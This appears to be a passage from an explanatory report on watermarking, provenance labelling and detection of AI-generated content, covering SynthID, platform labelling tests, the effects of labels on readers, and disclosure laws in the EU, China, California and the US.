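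Short posts are harder to identify. If 13 of 20 tokens are green, the proportion is 65 per cent, as in the example, but an ordinary writer would use at least that many green tokens about 13 per cent of the time. Predictable text is also hard to identify, because a model will nearly always follow "Barack" with "Obama", whichever list the name is on.

### Google's watermark for images

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google marks pictures. Google trained two neural networks together, an encoder that makes tiny changes to a finished picture and a decoder that detects them. During training, software cropped, compressed and otherwise altered the pictures so that the decoder would learn to recognise the mark after ordinary use. A limit on how much the encoder could change each picture kept the mark invisible.

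The team tested whether the mark was invisible by trying to pick the marked picture out of a pair. They wanted a mark they could spot no more often than by guessing. The mark can also contain a short message, which Google can use to tell apart pictures from different models.

Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a social network that checked 100 million photographs without watermarks each day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. The researchers expect decoders to check most of what people share on the web, so a platform would probably need a lower false alarm rate, and its decoder would then miss more watermarked images.

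Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. Anyone can now use Google's detector, which also recognises marks on content from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* states that Apple will join soon.

### When a mark is missing

Marks help ordinary viewers only if platforms read them and show the result. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five major platforms in autumn 2025. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent.

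The platforms did better in a second test, which Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* described in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Indicator made the test content with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have all promised to mark their output, so the platforms would probably do worse with a forger's material.

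Some failures had simple technical causes. Meta's generator attached a description that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA's work, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance records but sometimes use them only internally.

People can also run open-weight models that add no mark. OpenAI's checking tool therefore gives no firm result when it finds no mark (maxrave.dev, *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*).

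Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are synthetic and a checker finds marks on 60 of those 100. Of the 940 pictures without a detected mark, 40 are synthetic, or about 4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before the check. So a missing mark is slightly reassuring about a picture chosen at random, but much less so about one that someone had a motive to fake, because forgers will prefer generators that don't mark their output.

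### Detectors that don't need a mark

Other detectors look for traces that generators leave unintentionally, so they can catch some unmarked fakes. Early ones were inaccurate. A text detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it six months later.

Some newer detectors are much more accurate. The three in Graphite's study of web articles, for example, were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time on average. But the main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study missed more than a quarter of AI-generated English text and most of the AI-generated text in other languages.

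Detectors of AI-written text can also be unfair to non-native English speakers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays by such writers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

Detectors for pictures and video often do badly on material unlike their training data. Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, and the detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower than on older test sets. When Donald Trump posted a photograph of Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, The New York Times found detection tools little help in deciding whether it was real, according to Poynter.

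### What labels do to readers

Even a correct label is useful only if it improves readers' judgment. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by almost ten points, and it made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that most participants believed the labels.

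This reaction may be reasonable, because an argument can be good no matter who wrote it. A label should matter more on a photograph, but in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment, labeling edited pictures "AI-enhanced" did not prevent false memories.

Labels can make readers worse at telling true posts from false ones. Lin and Zhang tested AI labels on science posts with 433 people. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reported that the labels made correct posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. Readers who learn only that AI produced a post still don't know whether anyone checked it.

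Labelling some fakes may also lead people to trust the unlabelled ones more. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when fact-check warnings appeared on some false headlines, people became more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. Marking true headlines as verified removed this effect. AI labels might work differently, because people don't assume that every synthetic image is false. But two-thirds of the AI posts in Indicator's first test had no label, so if the effect applies, it could make most of the fakes on a platform more believable.

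### What the laws require

| Place | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers mark AI output in a form that machines can read, and those who publish deepfakes label them | 2 August 2026, with a delay for marks from older systems |
| China | Developers add visible labels and hidden data, and platforms check uploads | 1 September 2025 |
| California | Developers of large generators add hidden marks and offer a free detector | 2 August 2026, with duties for platforms from 2027 |
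| US, federal | Platforms remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request | May 2026 |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text. Organisations must clearly label any deepfakes they publish. They must also clearly label AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty to label deepfakes does not cover people who post them for personal, non-professional reasons, so many viral fakes may fall outside it.

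Most of these duties applied from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. It also banned systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images, with a grace period until the same date. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before 2 August, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes.

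The EU also published a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the European Commission (2026). xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, but they still have to obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU.

China makes platforms do more of the labelling. If a file's hidden data identifies it as synthetic, the platform must label it. If the data is missing but the user declares the use of AI, or the platform finds traces of it, the platform must label the content as possibly or apparently synthetic. This covers some unmarked fakes, but detector errors can also cause platforms to mislabel genuine pictures. Users can ask a developer for output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the developer keeps a log.

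California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. It applies to images, video and audio but not to text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Developers must add a hidden mark, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in what people post, and camera makers have duties from 2028. On 30 September 2026, the governor signed further laws that strengthen the act and prohibit people from deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

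US federal law targets particular abuses. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. In February 2024, after the robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

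### How well companies keep promises and obey laws

Technology companies had already tried to regulate themselves. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. They promised to develop watermarks and provenance tools, look for deceptive election content on their platforms and report on their progress. The accord had no penalties and let each company decide what response was appropriate.

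The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its tests of image generators the next month. Generators from the three signatories it tested, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, produced misleading election pictures in a third of tests, compared with 65 per cent for Midjourney, which had not signed. The tests came too early to show what the accord achieved, and companies that were already more careful may have been more willing to sign. X also signed, and six months later Grok's permissive image generator became available there.

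The accord covered only 2024, but Indicator's later tests of platforms suggest that whether a company had signed was a poor predictor of its long-term conduct. In March 2026, Pinterest, which was not an original signatory, did as well as LinkedIn, which was. Instagram did worst, although its owner, Meta, had signed. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that nobody could take such voluntary commitments seriously.

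Compliance with the new laws was also poor at first. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies with products large enough for California's law to apply. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that testers could not find a public detection tool from seven of them. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. Compliance may improve, since the duty was new. It is too early to judge compliance with the EU's deadline for older systems, which passed only on 2 December.

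### Whether a common rule removes the penalty for care

Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that in the "race to higher quality content", watermarking "can be an afterthought". If every company has to mark its output, customers who want unmarked pictures can't get them by switching to a competitor. In the race model, a minimum standard protects a careful developer in the same way.

Invisible watermarks put a developer at less of a disadvantage, because most customers never notice them. OpenAI now uses Google's watermark, which shows that direct competitors can share a safeguard. But both companies face the same legal duties, so it is hard to say how much of this cooperation is voluntary.

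Visible labels are more likely to drive customers away. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which emotional posts labelled as AI-generated got much less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. Google has already dropped Gemini's visible watermark. California's law does little to protect visible labels from competition, because it lets users decide whether to include them.

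Breaking a disclosure law also has to cost more than obeying it. California can fine a company $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, and the original act counts each day as a separate violation. If courts counted one violation per day, a company that ignored the law would owe about $150,000 a month. That equals the revenue from 7,500 subscribers paying $20 a month, so a company with a popular generator could profit by leaving out the marks. Only state authorities can enforce the act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so people harmed by an unmarked fake cannot sue under it. In the EU, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which a large company would find much harder to absorb.

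Open-weight models are the hardest to cover. The EU's marking duty applies to open-source systems too, and from 2027 California will forbid websites from knowingly offering downloadable generators that don't add the required marks. These rules could make unmarked generators harder to find, but they cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

Foreign developers may be less of a problem here than in other areas of AI regulation. California's law applies to any large generator that people in the state can use, and the EU's applies to companies wherever they are based. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes the two laws as creating a "de facto global standard". Chinese companies must also mark output from the services they offer at home. A developer that wants to sell in all three markets therefore gains little by refusing to build a marking system, though it could still switch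 the marks off elsewhere.

### Speech, privacy and cost

Critics object that compulsory labels force people to say things they don't want to say and can ruin a joke. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged a California law on deceptive election content. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October. He noted that the law's required label for parody would have filled the whole screen on an advert like Kohls's.

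Defenders of disclosure can reply that hidden marks don't interrupt a joke, and that the EU lets satirists and artists disclose AI use in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This answers the complaint about parody better than it answers the general objection to compelled speech. The EU allowance also leaves officials to decide what counts as satire, and a propagandist may claim that his fake was a joke.

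Provenance records also raise privacy concerns. Rose warns that a phone's serial number in a provenance record could endanger a whistleblower. C2PA's core standard doesn't require a creator's identity, and Rose wants users to be able to withhold details such as their location. But a witness who withholds the time and place of a video gives viewers less to check.

The remaining objection is that marking takes computing time and engineers, and a small company may have no engineers to spare. C2PA's standard is free to use, and Gowal and colleagues aim for a watermark that adds less than 10 per cent to the time it takes to generate a picture. About half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the EU's code by the end of July were small or recent companies, so the burden does not seem to deter all such companies.

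California's law also exempts generators with a million monthly users or fewer, which forgers could use instead. SB 1000, a bill to amend it, proposed to cover all generative AI systems, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That would close the gap, but small companies would have to pay to comply.
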